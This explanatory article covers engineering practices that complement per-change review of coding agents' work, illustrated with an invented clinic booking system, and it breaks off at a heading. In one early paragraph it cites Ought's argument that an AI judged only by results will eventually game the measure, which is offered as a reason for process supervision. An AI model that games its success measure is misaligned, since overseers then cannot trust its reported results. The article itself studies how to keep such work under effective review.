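# Project-level engineering practices that complement step-by-step review of AI work

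## Why reviewing each step can miss a flaw in the whole

Project-level engineering practices are how a software team keeps a whole system sound, as distinct from checking individual changes to it. Teams write down what the system must do before they build it, record the reasons for their design, state rules that must hold throughout the system, test the assembled product, and periodically review the entire design. These practices are older than AI, but they are relevant to AI work because AI models now write much software in small pieces, which people usually approve one at a time.

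The usual tool is a coding agent, an AI model that reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands and tests. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are examples. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent plans the work, edits the files and opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that somebody can review before merging. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, cite an estimate that 22% to 29% of active projects on the code-hosting site GitHub showed traces of agent use by early 2026.

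### What the reviewer of one change can see

A reviewer sees the lines that a change adds and removes, a few unchanged lines around them, and the results of automated tests. Many of these are unit tests, which run one small part of the program by itself, often with stand-ins for the parts around it, and check that a given input produces the expected output. From this, a competent reviewer can tell whether the code does what its description says and whether it handles unusual input. The reviewer can easily open the rest of the program, but has to suspect something before going to look. Reviewers can't see other things at all, such as a change that a colleague is approving the same afternoon, how the system behaves with four hundred people using it, or a feature that nobody thought to request.

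People review agents' work more than they used to, but the reviewer is often the person who set the task. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged ones had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the rate for code written by people. However, for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%.

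The same researchers analysed 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads about code review. Two complaints in them are relevant to whole systems. One is that agents' code looks polished, so reviewers relax. The other is that no person decided what the code was meant to do, so reviewers have to work that out before judging whether it is right. Practitioners disagree about whether AI reviewers help. Some say they catch security faults that span several files, while one complains that they miss code that will have problems under load. The researchers treat these opinions as hypotheses to test.

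The purpose of the work also gets lost between changes. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* that when a developer states the intent only in a chat, it disappears when the session ends, and neither teammates nor later agents can read it. The next agent starts with no memory of the project and has only the code and whatever someone wrote down.

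### Short tasks and the judgement of the whole

This is a problem for people who want to limit AI to short tasks that humans set and check. *The spectrum* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, gives one version of that position. Ought argued for supervising how an AI system works, because a system judged only by results will eventually have a reason to game the measure of results. It proposed reducing a long task to "independently meaningful short-horizon tasks" and supervising those. But by Ought's own account, programmers trust an algorithm because they have reasoned about both what each function does and how the functions fit together. If people approve the pieces but nobody works out how they fit together, only half of that reasoning has been done, and nobody has judged the whole. Ought also allows that the AI system may split up the task itself, in which case it does much of the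 design as well.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA, a training method that optimises an AI agent for one step at a time, so whoever approves each step has to think ahead to later ones.

### A booking system that passes every review

In an invented example, a British clinic wants its patients to book online, and its one developer has a coding agent build the system in a series of small pull requests. One adds a calendar of appointment slots and another adds the booking page. Later ones add a waiting list, which gives a cancelled slot to the next patient in the queue, and then a service that texts each patient a reminder the day before their appointment. The developer reads every change and finds nothing wrong, and every unit test passes, but the finished system has two serious faults.

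One fault can give two patients the same slot. The booking page handles its requests one at a time, checking that a slot is free and then writing the patient's name into it. This works on its own because the page updates the calendar before it handles the next request. The waiting list works the same way, but the two run at the same time. Suppose someone cancels a 10:00 appointment on Tuesday. The booking page, serving Mrs Shah, checks the slot and finds it free. A few milliseconds later, before the page has written anything, the waiting list checks the slot for Mr Evans and also finds it free. Both then write a name into the slot and send a confirmation, so two people turn up for one appointment. Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on the timing of two processes. A unit test of the booking page cannot produce it, because the waiting list is not running during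 that test.

The other fault concerns the time of day. The calendar stores a ten o'clock appointment as 10:00 in local time. The reminder service reads the entry as UTC, the international reference time, which does not shift for summer, and converts it to British time. From late October to late March, British time matches UTC and the reminder is correct. In summer, British clocks run an hour ahead, so the service announces a 10:00 appointment as 11:00 and the patient arrives an hour late. Even a unit test with a July date would pass, because it would give the service 10:00 UTC and expect 11:00, which is the correct conversion. A reviewer would probably approve the service too, because storing times in UTC is common good practice, even though this calendar does not do so.

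### The kinds of whole-system flaw

Both are whole-system flaws, which can't be seen in any single change and appear only when the parts are combined. There are several overlapping kinds.

The reminder fault is a case of parts built on different assumptions. In *Architectural mismatch*, Garlan, Allen and Ockerbloom (1995) attributed the difficulty of building systems from existing parts to this problem. Each part is built on unstated assumptions about its surroundings, and these conflict with the surroundings or with the assumptions behind other parts.

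Coding agents have the same trouble when they work in parallel. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents two different features to add to the same open-source library, after confirming that the features were compatible. Each agent could message its partner but saw only its own assignment. The researchers then merged the two agents' code and ran the tests for both features. Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half as often as a single agent that built both features. Those are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Some of the failures were conflicting edits, which a merge tool would flag.

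Double booking breaks the rule that a slot belongs to at most one patient. This rule is global, meaning it has to hold across the entire system. Projects have many global rules, and tests cover few of them. Yu and Wang (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, collected 1,787 design constraints from pull requests in six projects and linked them to 495 tasks for agents. Many of the constraints were only implicit in old review discussions. Telling the agent which constraints applied reduced the violations, but many remained.

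Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, gives the most direct count of how often correct changes add up to a faulty program. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received sixty consecutive change requests, each adding or revising a business rule in one small web application. Every request started a fresh session, so only the code carried over. Sagenschneider ran the series a hundred times, using two designs of the application and five ways of steering the agent, for 6,000 changes in all. Over the last twelve requests, 98% to 100% of the changes passed the tests for their own rule. But the agent kept breaking old rules, so the program passed the tests for every rule so far after only 3% to 33% of those changes, depending on the design and the steering.

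One unrepaired break counts against every later point in the run, so the 3% figure does not mean that 97% of the changes did damage. The agent also never saw the tests, whereas most teams rerun their old tests on every change and would have caught some of the damage.

In one of the five arrangements, a second AI agent reviewed each change and the first agent then acted on the review. This did not help, as the program passed everything at 3.3% of points in one design and 12.5% in the other, compared with 26.7% and 32.5% without a reviewer. However, that reviewer was assessing how coherent the code was, so the result is weak evidence about a reviewer that looks for broken rules.

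Other flaws break no rules but make the program hard to change. The same logic may be repeated in several places, or every part may come to depend on every other. These are flaws in architecture, which is how a system is divided into parts and which parts may depend on which. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) reports three trials in which an agent got a full list of required features but no guidance on structure. The agent delivered every feature in a working system, but built all of it around one shared store of data with no boundaries between services. Adding a short prose description of the intended architecture raised the overall judge score from 5.08 to 8.42. Part of the gap arose because the agent without the description lost marks for not following an architecture it had never been shown.

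Tangles in the code can also compound, because a poor early choice becomes the foundation for the next step, according to *SlopCodeBench* (2026). It is unclear how much this affects real projects. A study by Larsen and Moghaddam, cited by Ghimire and Damian, found no change in the number of architectural "smells" (recognised signs of bad structure) after Java projects adopted agents.

A missing part is even harder to spot in review, because there is no line of code to object to. *Context Before Code* (2026), an experience report on two systems built with AI, gives a mild example. The AI tools readily produced interfaces for updating a system's stored memory and logging citations, but could not infer the policies that should govern them. People had to notice the gap and design the policies.

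The same report describes a speed fault. Early prototypes ran their AI models synchronously, so the program waited for the model to finish before doing anything else. This is harmless when one person is trying the program but causes delays when many people use it, and the report concludes that such decisions cannot wait. Changes can also combine to create a security fault. Suppose one change protects private documents by giving each a web address too long to guess, and a later change records every address visited in a log that outside contractors can read. Each change looks reasonable in review, but together they let the contractors open the documents.

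### Design decisions that nobody reviews as such

Some of these flaws begin with a choice that no person made. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecture Without Architects* that coding agents now constantly make architectural decisions, and that almost nobody reviews them as decisions. For example, an agent asked to build a to-do app with a login chooses a database, a login system and a hosting arrangement without recording why. A team might have debated these choices for days, but the agent makes them in seconds and delivers them together in the code.

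The paper surveys six tools and describes five ways this happens. Different models write differently structured code, so choosing a model is a design choice. An agent that splits a job among sub-agents also sets the boundaries between parts. If nobody has set rules, the agent follows patterns from its training data. Project templates come with the framework and database already selected. The tool's protocol for connecting to outside services determines how the finished system will connect to them.

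Konrad and colleagues illustrated the effect of wording by having Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts. When the chatbot had to answer product questions from a list of FAQs, Claude Code wrote 141 lines of code in two files. When the chatbot had to return answers in a fixed data format and check them against it, Claude Code wrote 472 lines in four files, adding a validator, a retry mechanism and a fallback. When the chatbot had three tools to call, such as one for looking up an account, Claude Code wrote 827 lines in six files and added a database.

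This is thin evidence. The researchers ran each prompt once, with one tool, and they call the exercise an illustration. The prompts also ask for different things, and a chatbot that can look up accounts needs more code than one that reads out FAQs, whether a person or an AI writes it. The researchers also didn't count how many of the agents' decisions go unreviewed.

Sagenschneider's experiment is a better test of wording, because the sixty requests stayed the same while the instructions around them varied. In the version built on Spring, a common framework for Java programs, 34% of all the editing was in a single file when the agent got only the request. When the prompt also contained a formula for scoring the code's structure, the figure was 12%. The program's total complexity changed far less. In the other version, built on Sagenschneider's own framework, each rule becomes a separate function,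 and the instructions barely changed where the agent made its edits. The evidence is limited, with only one codebase for each design. It does support Konrad and colleagues' main point that a sentence in a prompt can reshape a system, and a reviewer reading the sixty changes one by one would have had little occasion to notice.

### Five practices that look at the whole

Konrad and colleagues want teams to review prompts as design documents and to record what agents decide. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) describes a focus group of software architects who said that decision records now also serve as agents' memory between sessions. Recording decisions is one of five practices that cover what the review of single changes leaves out. The pairing of practices with flaws below is loose, since a good test of the assembled system, for instance, can also expose a broken rule.

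| Practice | What people do | Flaw it chiefly targets |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a specification first | State what the system must do, and how one will know that it does | A missing part nobody asked for |
| Recording design decisions | Keep a short dated note of each choice, its reasons and the rejected alternatives | Parts that assume different things |
| Stating and enforcing invariants | Write down what must stay true through every change, and have a program check it | A broken global rule |
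| Testing the assembled system | Run the parts together, as users would | Clashing assumptions, and speed or security faults that arise in combination |
| Reviewing the whole design at intervals | Read the system as a whole, apart from any one change | Duplicated or tangled structure |

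## Writing the specification before the work begins

Writing a specification, or spec, before the code mainly guards against leaving out parts because nobody asked for them. In spec-driven development, the implementation follows the written spec rather than the chat with the agent.

Software engineers have recommended writing specifications first for five decades, but most projects skipped them because they took too long to write. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this may have changed, because an agent can read ordinary language and draft a spec in minutes. They found 470,795 spec files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories (a repository holds a project's files and their history), and 99.7% of the files dated from 2025 or later.

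Three of the main tools are GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and Fission AI's OpenSpec. They set up the files and give the agent its instructions. A plain text document also works. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, three of whom used no dedicated tool.

### The steps in order

The developer first decides whether the task needs a spec. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) advises that a spec may be overkill for throwaway prototypes, short solo projects and exploratory coding, where nobody yet knows what the program should be. Eight of the practitioners interviewed decided by the size or complexity of the task, and seven by its risk or uncertainty. Risk is probably the better guide to whole-system flaws. For example, the waiting list in the clinic's booking system is a small feature, but it double-books patients because it shares a calendar with the booking page.

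If the task needs a spec, the developer states its purpose and its non-goals, the things the system deliberately won't do. An agent guesses at anything the spec leaves out. Piskala's example is the prompt "Add photo sharing to my app", which leaves the agent to choose the file formats, the size limit and the permissions.

Then come the acceptance criteria. Each is a condition, checkable from outside the code, that the finished work must meet. Kiro and OpenSpec both write them in three parts: a starting situation (given), an event (when) and the expected result (then). They should cover edge cases, meaning unusual situations such as two people acting at the same moment. Part of the clinic's spec might read:

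> Purpose: Patients can book and cancel appointments online, join a waiting list for cancelled slots, and get a text reminder the day before.
>
> Non-goals: Online payment and appointments at other clinics.
>
> 1. A slot must never belong to more than one patient, whichever part of the system fills it. Given a newly free slot at 10:00 on Tuesday, when Mrs Shah books it online at the same moment as the waiting list assigns it to Mr Evans, then one of them gets the slot and only that person gets a confirmation.
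>
> 2. Every message to a patient must give the appointment in British local time. Given an appointment at 10:00 on 14 July, when the reminder goes out on 13 July, then it gives the time as 10:00. The same applies to an appointment at 10:00 on 14 January.
>
> 3. Cancelling an appointment must also cancel its reminder.

The rule about slots would expose the double booking, because checking the rule requires running the booking page and the waiting list together.

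The rule about local time would expose the reminder fault because it covers every step from the entry in the clinic's calendar to the text on the patient's phone. When the reminder service reads 10:00 as UTC, the January case passes, but the July case fails because the text gives the time as 11:00.

Without the rule about cancelling, developers could leave out the link between the cancellation feature and the reminder service. Each could work perfectly on its own while patients still got reminders for cancelled appointments.

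I wrote

 these lines with both faults already in view, and a developer who has never met a race condition wouldn't think to describe one. But any receptionist could explain that two patients must not share a slot. From there, the developer only has to ask which parts of the system can fill a slot.

The agent can help find such cases. Spec Kit has a "clarify" command, which GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* places before planning. The agent asks about anything underspecified and adds the answers to the spec. For the clinic, it might ask how much time a patient on the waiting list gets to turn down a slot.

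A person then reads the draft and corrects or approves it. In GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, the post that launched Spec Kit in September 2025, the agent does most of the writing while the developer steers and verifies. That includes checking whether the spec describes what the developer wants and whether the AI has missed any edge cases.

After approval, the agent writes a technical plan and splits the work into tasks small enough to build and test separately. Splitting the work again makes flaws in the whole system hard to see. For example, the rule that a slot belongs to one patient applies to both the booking task and the waiting-list task, but either can look finished without enforcing it. Someone should therefore check such rules again when all the tasks are done.

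The agent implements the tasks, and the developer or another agent compares the result with the spec. Where the two differ, Piskala advises fixing the code if the spec was right and revising the spec if it was wrong. If the team decides to keep the spec, it then updates the document whenever the intended behaviour changes.

### How the tools arrange the steps

Spec Kit, Kiro and OpenSpec all use separate documents for what the system should do, how to build it and what tasks that requires. They differ more in who has to approve the work and what happens to the spec afterwards.

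| | Spec Kit | Kiro | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to build | Spec | Requirements | Proposal, then changes to the existing specs |
| How to build it | Plan | Design | Design |
| Tasks | Task list | Task list that refers to the numbered requirements | Checklist |
| Human approval | The user starts each step | Between phases | Not required |
| Check against the spec | A command compares the code with the spec and adds tasks for any gaps | Optional tests based on the requirements | An optional command for each change |
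| Afterwards | The team chooses | One current spec for each feature | The changes merge into the current spec, and their record goes into an archive |

Spec Kit also begins with a "constitution", a file of standing principles for the whole project. Its full sequence has nine steps, including a checklist for the quality of requirements and a search for conflicts between the spec, the plan and the tasks. GitHub offers a five-step version for smaller features. OpenSpec's *Concepts* recommends a short spec for most changes and a fuller one for riskier changes, such as those involving security, data migrations or more than one team.

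The tools also differ in how long a spec is meant to last. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, described three levels. In spec-first work, a team writes the spec before the code and may then throw it away. In spec-anchored work, the team keeps the spec and edits it as the feature changes. In spec-as-source work, people edit only the spec, and an AI model generates the code from it.

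Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, found only one tool exploring the spec-as-source level, a test version of the Tessl Framework. It put a do-not-edit comment at the top of each code file. But when she generated code several times from the same spec, the results varied, and she had to keep making the spec more specific to get repeatable code. Piskala recommends spec-as-source only where people already trust the generator, as in car engine control, where engineers produce certified code from a graphical model.

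Böckeler also tried Kiro and Spec Kit, and both produced more paperwork than the tasks needed. Kiro turned one small bug into four user stories (short descriptions of what a user wants) with 16 acceptance criteria. With Spec Kit, she asked for a feature that built on existing code. The agent researched that code and wrote notes on it. It then mistook the notes for a new specification and duplicated the existing classes, which is a whole-system flaw.

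One engineer ran these trials in September 2025, and the tools and agents have changed since. Kiro's *Best practices*, for example, now treats feature specs, bugfix specs and quick fixes separately.

### What developers do with specs

Agarwal and colleagues compared the tools' instructions with what developers do. They analysed the 21 interviews, eight of them with people who had built spec tools, and 99 relevant Reddit posts and comments. They also examined 266 public repositories, each with at least ten stars from other users and at least ten commits (saved sets of changes) to its specs. OpenSpec and Spec Kit account for 89% of the files in these repositories, so the figures mostly describe projects that use those two tools.

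People wrote specs mainly for new features. The researchers had an AI model classify a sample of 1,000 documents and estimated that 82.0% of specs described new features and 16.5% described fixes. A document could count as both. Practitioners commonly skipped the spec for bugs and small tasks, and one explained that in an emergency "there is no time for spec-driven development and the whole flow". But an emergency fix can also break a rule that the rest of the system depends on.

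Few people seem to have worked on each spec. Of the spec files with a recorded history, 98.3% had a single author. Bots wrote 68.5% of the comments attached to particular lines of a spec, and 210 of the 266 repositories had no such comments. Colleagues may have discussed the specs elsewhere, and companies may do more of this than open-source projects.

The person in charge often doesn't read the whole spec. Seven interviewees reviewed their specs in full, seven skimmed them or read parts, and five left the review mainly to agents. Full review was typical of organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specs together. Partial reading can be sensible, since the acceptance criteria matter more than the background written for the agent, but a reader who skims may miss a line that conflicts with another feature.

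Eighteen of the 21 interviewees said specs made agents' work more reliable, but they couldn't separate the effect of specs from that of improvements in AI models over the same period. People who volunteer for a study of specs are also likely to be keener on them than most developers. One team on Reddit used specs for months and concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code".

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit of writing a spec may come less from giving it to the agent than from working out what to ask for. If so, any form of planning first would work as well, including the planning modes built into many coding agents. They propose an experiment in which some developers write a spec and give it to the agent, others write one and withhold it, and others write none.

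### How much of the "how" to include

Tool makers mostly keep implementation detail out of the spec and put it in a separate plan. By OpenSpec's quick test, a detail probably doesn't belong in the spec if the implementation could change without changing the behaviour visible from outside. But Agarwal and colleagues estimated that 77.6% of specs contained implementation detail, and in 58.2% it took up a section or more.

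Users have good reason to write detailed specifications, because an agent can't guess a company's internal interfaces or domain rules. Some interviewees also added detail where they thought the agent was weak. That extra detail should matter less as models improve, but users will still need to specify the interfaces and rules.

A sentence in the specification such as "the calendar stores times in British local time" would have prevented the clinic's reminder fault. Patients never see this technical detail, but the reminder service depends on it, and OpenSpec's guidance includes behaviour that other systems rely on. A reasonable rule is to include technical facts that another part of the system depends on, and leave the rest to the plan.

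A spec can also be too detailed. Among specs with implementation detail, 75% named things such as classes, functions, file paths or library versions. These names change when someone reorganises the code, even if the program behaves the same, so the researchers expect detailed specs to go out of date sooner, though they didn't measure this. Piskala adds that a spec that reads like code has lost its purpose, because it dictates the solution instead of describing the need.

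Agarwal and colleagues recommend keeping the intended behaviour in a lasting spec and marking implementation sections as belonging to one change. Project-wide conventions can go in a shared instruction file that agents read.

### Drift, decay and old specs

Code can stop matching its spec in two ways. In implementation drift, the agent departs from the spec while building. In spec decay, the code changes later and nobody updates the spec.

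Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the difference between drift and decay with a login session. If the spec requires a session to expire after 30 minutes and the agent builds one that lasts 60, that is drift, and someone should correct the code. If the agent builds the 30-minute session correctly, but the team later decides on 60 minutes and changes only the code, that is decay, and someone should correct the spec. In both cases the spec has 30 and the code has 60, so an automatic comparison can find the disagreement, but only a person who knows what the team intended can tell which side is wrong.

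Eight interviewees described drift and seven described decay. People who saw drift tended to blame their instructions or the model, and wrote their unstated conventions into instruction files. People who saw decay blamed incomplete or unconnected specs, and either limited what their specs covered or linked the specs together. Several interviewees built their own checks, such as scheduled reviews by an agent, but these could be unreliable, and one checking command worked about half the time.

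Decay matters only if a team keeps its specs, and practitioners disagree about whether to. Ten interviewees maintained a current spec, six kept a growing record with a new spec for each change, and three discarded specs after implementation but kept some other record, such as acceptance tests or notes in each folder. GitHub's *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project* leaves the choice to the team, which can leave each spec unchanged as a historical record, maintain it as a current contract, or update it with discoveries made during coding.

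In the repositories, 81.5% of spec files had only one recorded commit, which suggests that people rarely return to them. However, the count misses edits made before a file was moved, and OpenSpec moves the record of every completed change into its archive. Those records aren't supposed to change anyway. Among OpenSpec's current specs, which are supposed to change, only 47.4% had a single commit and 30.2% had three or more. Even a spec with a single commit may still be accurate, since the behaviour it describes may not have changed either.

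Archiving old specs preserves a project's history, but an agent that searches the archive may follow outdated intentions. Discarding specs avoids that problem but loses the history. Keeping a spec current takes more effort, but it helps most against whole-system flaws because the next agent can read the rules that apply now.

Organising specs by feature also helps. Spec Kit and OpenSpec both start a new spec for each change, which can reproduce the weakness of reviewing each change alone. The clinic could have a complete spec for the booking page and another for the waiting list, with neither covering what happens when someone using the booking page and someone on the waiting list want the same slot. OpenSpec reduces the problem by merging each change into a spec for the whole feature. GitHub's guide for existing projects suggests also listing in each new spec what must stay the same. In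 its example, a request to export orders also requires the existing filters, permissions and data format to remain intact.

Keeping a spec can also save work when similar tasks recur. Microsoft's *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes a team that wrote one reusable spec for adding new types of asset, then recorded only how each one differed. The time per addition fell from two or three weeks to a few days, although this is the company's own account and part of the gain came from making the software configurable.

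### When the agent writes the spec too

Nearly all the practitioners in the interviews had agents draft their specs. GitHub intends Spec Kit to work this way, but it weakens the spec as a check. If one agent writes the spec, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can enter all three, and every test will still pass.

In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) studied an extreme case. Eighteen pairs of students had one week to build an application of at least 100,000 lines with coding agents. They had to write a dated spec for each part before its code, and label each commit with the agent and spec behind it.

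Agents committed 69% of the 277 specs. Students declared only 1% as handwritten, and the rest had no declared origin. The researchers found 27 prompts asking an agent for a spec, with a median length of 120 words. The shortest had four words, which translate into English as "you can write the spec". By formal measures, the specs committed by agents were better than those with no declared origin. They were more than three times as long, and 91% had acceptance criteria, compared with 73%.

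The specs had less influence on the code than the assignment intended. Only 39% of the added lines came from commits that pointed to an existing spec, and students revised only 12% of specs after implementation began. The 39% figure is shaky because three teams padded their projects with generated code that the application never used, and those projects made up 69% of all the code. Almost none of the lines in two of these projects could be traced to a spec, while all of the lines in the third could. Some teams also labelled their commits badly, so a missing link doesn't always mean the agent ignored the spec.

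Many students didn't feel in control of the result. Only a third agreed that the spec was truly theirs. More than half disagreed that they could explain any part of the code to a colleague, or modify it without the agent. One student recalled that the tests kept passing even though some requirements in the spec hadn't been built.

Students on teams whose agents wrote more of the specs reported about as much ownership as the others, so the data don't support blaming any lack of ownership on the agents' writing of the specs. Students who had read more of the generated code did report more ownership of it, with a moderate correlation of 0.43. The sample was only 33 students under severe time pressure, and a correlation can't show that reading caused the difference. Still, the results suggest that people lose less ownership by letting an agent draft the specs than by not reading the code it generates.

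Interviews with 21 professionals also support this. Eleven of them set or checked the acceptance criteria themselves, or defined or reviewed the tests. Two of those eleven described verification as hard or unsolved, compared with six of the other ten. Agarwal and colleagues therefore advise people to write or approve the acceptance criteria even when an agent produces everything else. For the clinic, that means spending a few minutes reading three short rules closely.

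### Is this waterfall planning again?

Waterfall development means finishing the requirements, then the design, then the code, then the tests. It has a poor reputation because people often learn what they need only when they can use the software, and by then the plan is hard to change. Spec-driven development looks similar, and in its launch post GitHub tells developers not to start a new phase until they have fully validated the current one.

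Böckeler makes much the same criticism without using the word "waterfall". She thinks developers have kept control of software best by working in small, iterative steps, so she is sceptical of extensive design up front. She also compares spec-as-source tools with model-driven development, an earlier attempt to generate programs from formal models. That approach was too cumbersome to catch on for business software. She worries that the new tools could combine its inflexibility with the unpredictability of AI models.

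The tools' makers reply that changing course now takes little effort. GitHub suggests updating the spec, regenerating the plan and letting the agent redo the work. OpenSpec describes itself as "iterative not waterfall" and lets people write or revise its documents in any order.

This reply is strongest for small specs. Excluding OpenSpec's change records, the median project in the repositories had 19 specs of 673 words each, which looks more like a series of modest plans than one large design. Some interviewees also revised their specs throughout implementation. Only three specified the whole system before writing code, which sometimes took months.

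The reply is weaker once a system is in use. An agent can rewrite code quickly, but the clinic would still have to move its existing appointments to a new calendar and tell patients about the change. Rewriting code quickly also helps only if someone notices that the spec is wrong, which is less likely when the spec is long and nobody reads it closely. Some of the developers interviewed built a prototype first when they had only a vague idea of what they wanted, then wrote the spec after trying it.

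## Recording design decisions so that later work respects them

The clinic's specification covers what patients should see, but the reminder fault came from two conflicting design choices inside the system, and nobody had written down either one. An architecture decision record, or ADR, is a short dated document that records one design decision, its context, the rejected alternatives and the consequences. Whoever works on the system next can build on the decision instead of guessing what it was.

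### What goes into a record

Michael Nygard coined the name "architecture decision record" in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a blog post that he laid out as a decision record. The format has a title and four sections. The context section describes the facts and pressures behind the decision in neutral language. The decision section gives the team's response in full sentences that begin "We will". The status section reads "proposed" until the team agrees and "accepted" afterwards. The consequences section lists all the decision's effects, including the bad ones. The record is one or two pages long, and the team keeps it as a text file beside the code.

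Nygard's form has no section for rejected alternatives. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), an entry on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, recommends listing every serious alternative with its pros and cons. It also suggests noting how confident the team is in the decision and which changes in circumstances should lead the team to reconsider. Listing the alternatives helps an agent, which may otherwise propose a rejected design again.

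Most choices don't need a record. Nygard limited records to decisions that affect a system's structure, dependencies, interfaces, construction techniques or general qualities such as speed and security. For the clinic's booking page, that includes how its parts store times but not what colour it is. A practical test is whether someone who doesn't know about the choice could break the system while working on a different part.

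The best time to write a decision record is before the code, while its status is still "proposed" and colleagues can object. Writing the decision down often reveals disagreements that would not have come up in conversation. With coding agents, though, many design choices first appear in a finished pull request. A reviewer who notices a new database there can ask for a record in the same pull request. If nobody can explain why the project needs the database, the reviewer has good reason to reject the change.

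Suppose the clinic's developer has found both faults and chosen how to repair them. Each record should hold one decision, so the developer writes two:

> **ADR 4: UTC for stored appointment times.** **Status:** Accepted, 3 August 2026. **Context:** The calendar holds appointments in British local time, but the reminder service reads them as UTC, so its summer reminders give times an hour late. Our text-message provider and server logs also use UTC. **Decision:** We will store every appointment time in UTC and convert it to British time only when we show it to a person. **Rejected alternative:** Keeping local time everywhere would make the database easier to read, but we would have to convert times for every outside service. **Consequences:** We must convert all existing appointments once. Every screen and message needs a conversion, and any we forget will show the wrong time only in summer.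 If Britain changes its clock rules, we must recalculate future appointments. **Reconsider if:** Britain changes its clock rules, or the clinic opens a branch in another time zone.

> **ADR 5: A single writer for appointment slots**\
> **Status:** Accepted, 3 August 2026.\
> **Context:** The booking page and the waiting list each checked that a slot was free and then wrote a name into it. When both did this at once, two patients got the same slot.\
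> **Decision:** Only the booking service will write to slots. Every other part will send it a request, and it will check and fill the slot in one step that no other request can interrupt.\
> **Rejected alternatives:** Each part could lock the slot itself, but double bookings could return if somebody forgot to add the lock. A nightly search would find double bookings only after both patients had confirmations.\
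> **Consequences:** Nobody can book while the booking service is down. Every part that asks for a slot must handle a refusal.\
> **Reconsider if:** Requests start to queue at busy times.

Storing times in local time would also have fixed the reminder bug, if every part of the system had done so. The record establishes which convention applies, and a developer who later wonders why the database shows 09:00 for a 10:00 appointment in July can look it up.

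When a team changes a decision, it writes a new record instead of editing the old one. It marks the old record as superseded, with a link to the replacement, and never reuses a number. For example, if the clinic opened a branch in Spain, ADR 9 might require each appointment to have its own time zone. The developer would then change only the status of ADR 4, to "Superseded by ADR 9", and the old text would still explain how the system stored its earlier appointments.

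Few projects keep such records. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) draws on a GitHub search by Buchgeher and colleagues that found 921 repositories with at least one record. About half of them had five or fewer. The search predates coding agents, so the practice may have spread since.

*Context Matters* (Gupta, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lack of decision records to incentives, because the architect writes them now and future maintainers get most of the benefit. Coding agents can reduce the architect's work by writing the first draft, and the record may be useful the same afternoon, when the next agent session needs it.

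Gupta and colleagues tested AI drafts of decision records using more than 4,500 records from 750 repositories. They gave AI models the title of a record, with or without earlier records from the same project, and compared the drafts with what people had written. Including the three to five most recent records gave the best balance of quality and cost. Choosing earlier records by topic helped slightly, mainly for decisions that affected many parts of the system. However, a draft can resemble the human-written record and still contain an invented reason, so whoever made the decision should supply the reason.

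### Why an agent needs the reason as well as the rule

Nygard worried about newcomers who come across an old decision without knowing its purpose. They can accept it even if circumstances have changed, or reverse it and break something that depends on it. Human newcomers learn the reasons over several weeks by reading code and asking colleagues, but Ghimire and Damian describe an agent as a newcomer at the start of every session.

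The recorded reason for a rule shows where the rule applies. Suppose the clinic's agent has been told only that the system stores times in UTC, and the developer asks it to add patients' dates of birth. If it treats a birthday on 14 July as midnight British time and converts that to UTC, it gets 11 p.m. on 13 July, and the patient's date of birth is wrong. ADR 4 is about appointments, which several services have to read as the same moment, so it doesn't apply to a date of birth, which is a calendar date rather than a moment.

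Knowing the reason for a rule can also help an agent apply it to cases its wording doesn't cover. If the developer asks for a way to block out a slot for a staff meeting, an agent that knows only the rule might decide that this isn't a booking and write to the calendar directly. If it had also read the account of the double booking in ADR 5, it could work out that having any second writer to the calendar is dangerous.

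Ghimire and Damian cite a census of popular GitHub projects in which 74% of the directives to agents gave no reason. The experiments described below don't compare a rule with a reason against the same rule without one, so the case for giving reasons rests on argument and on long experience with human newcomers.

### Putting the record in front of the agent

A design record affects an agent's work only if the agent reads it. Teams usually reach the agent through a context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent loads at the start of every session. This file can contain the full records or a short index of them, or the team can leave the agent to look up records by topic.

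Loading whole records is simplest, and it is practical for small projects, since repositories in the collection that Gupta and colleagues used had only six records on average. But the agent then processes every record on every task, including those about parts of the system it won't touch.

An index has one line for each decision in force, giving the rule and the location of the full record. The clinic's index might include "Only the booking service writes to slots; see ADR 5". In *I cut my agent's instruction file by 62% and kept every rule* (2026), one developer describes a similar arrangement. The rules stayed in the file that the agent always loads, while most of the procedures and explanations moved to separate named files, which shrank the main file from 54,825 bytes to 21,026. OpenAI also used a short file that points to longer documents, in a project that a later section describes.

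Looking up records by topic keeps the context file shortest, but the agent has to suspect that a relevant decision exists. An agent adding a screen for the reception desk might search for "reception" and never find ADR 5. An index is therefore safer for rules that apply across the system.

Some evidence suggests that agents use what a team records. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) adapted the decision record for Claude Code and added a project memory for lessons from finished work. In one project, the agent proposed eight entries and the researchers approved three. The decision record, specification and plan for the next feature cited the approved entries. The researchers were studying their own workflow and had no comparison group, so it's unclear whether the entries improved the result.

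### Does written guidance help?

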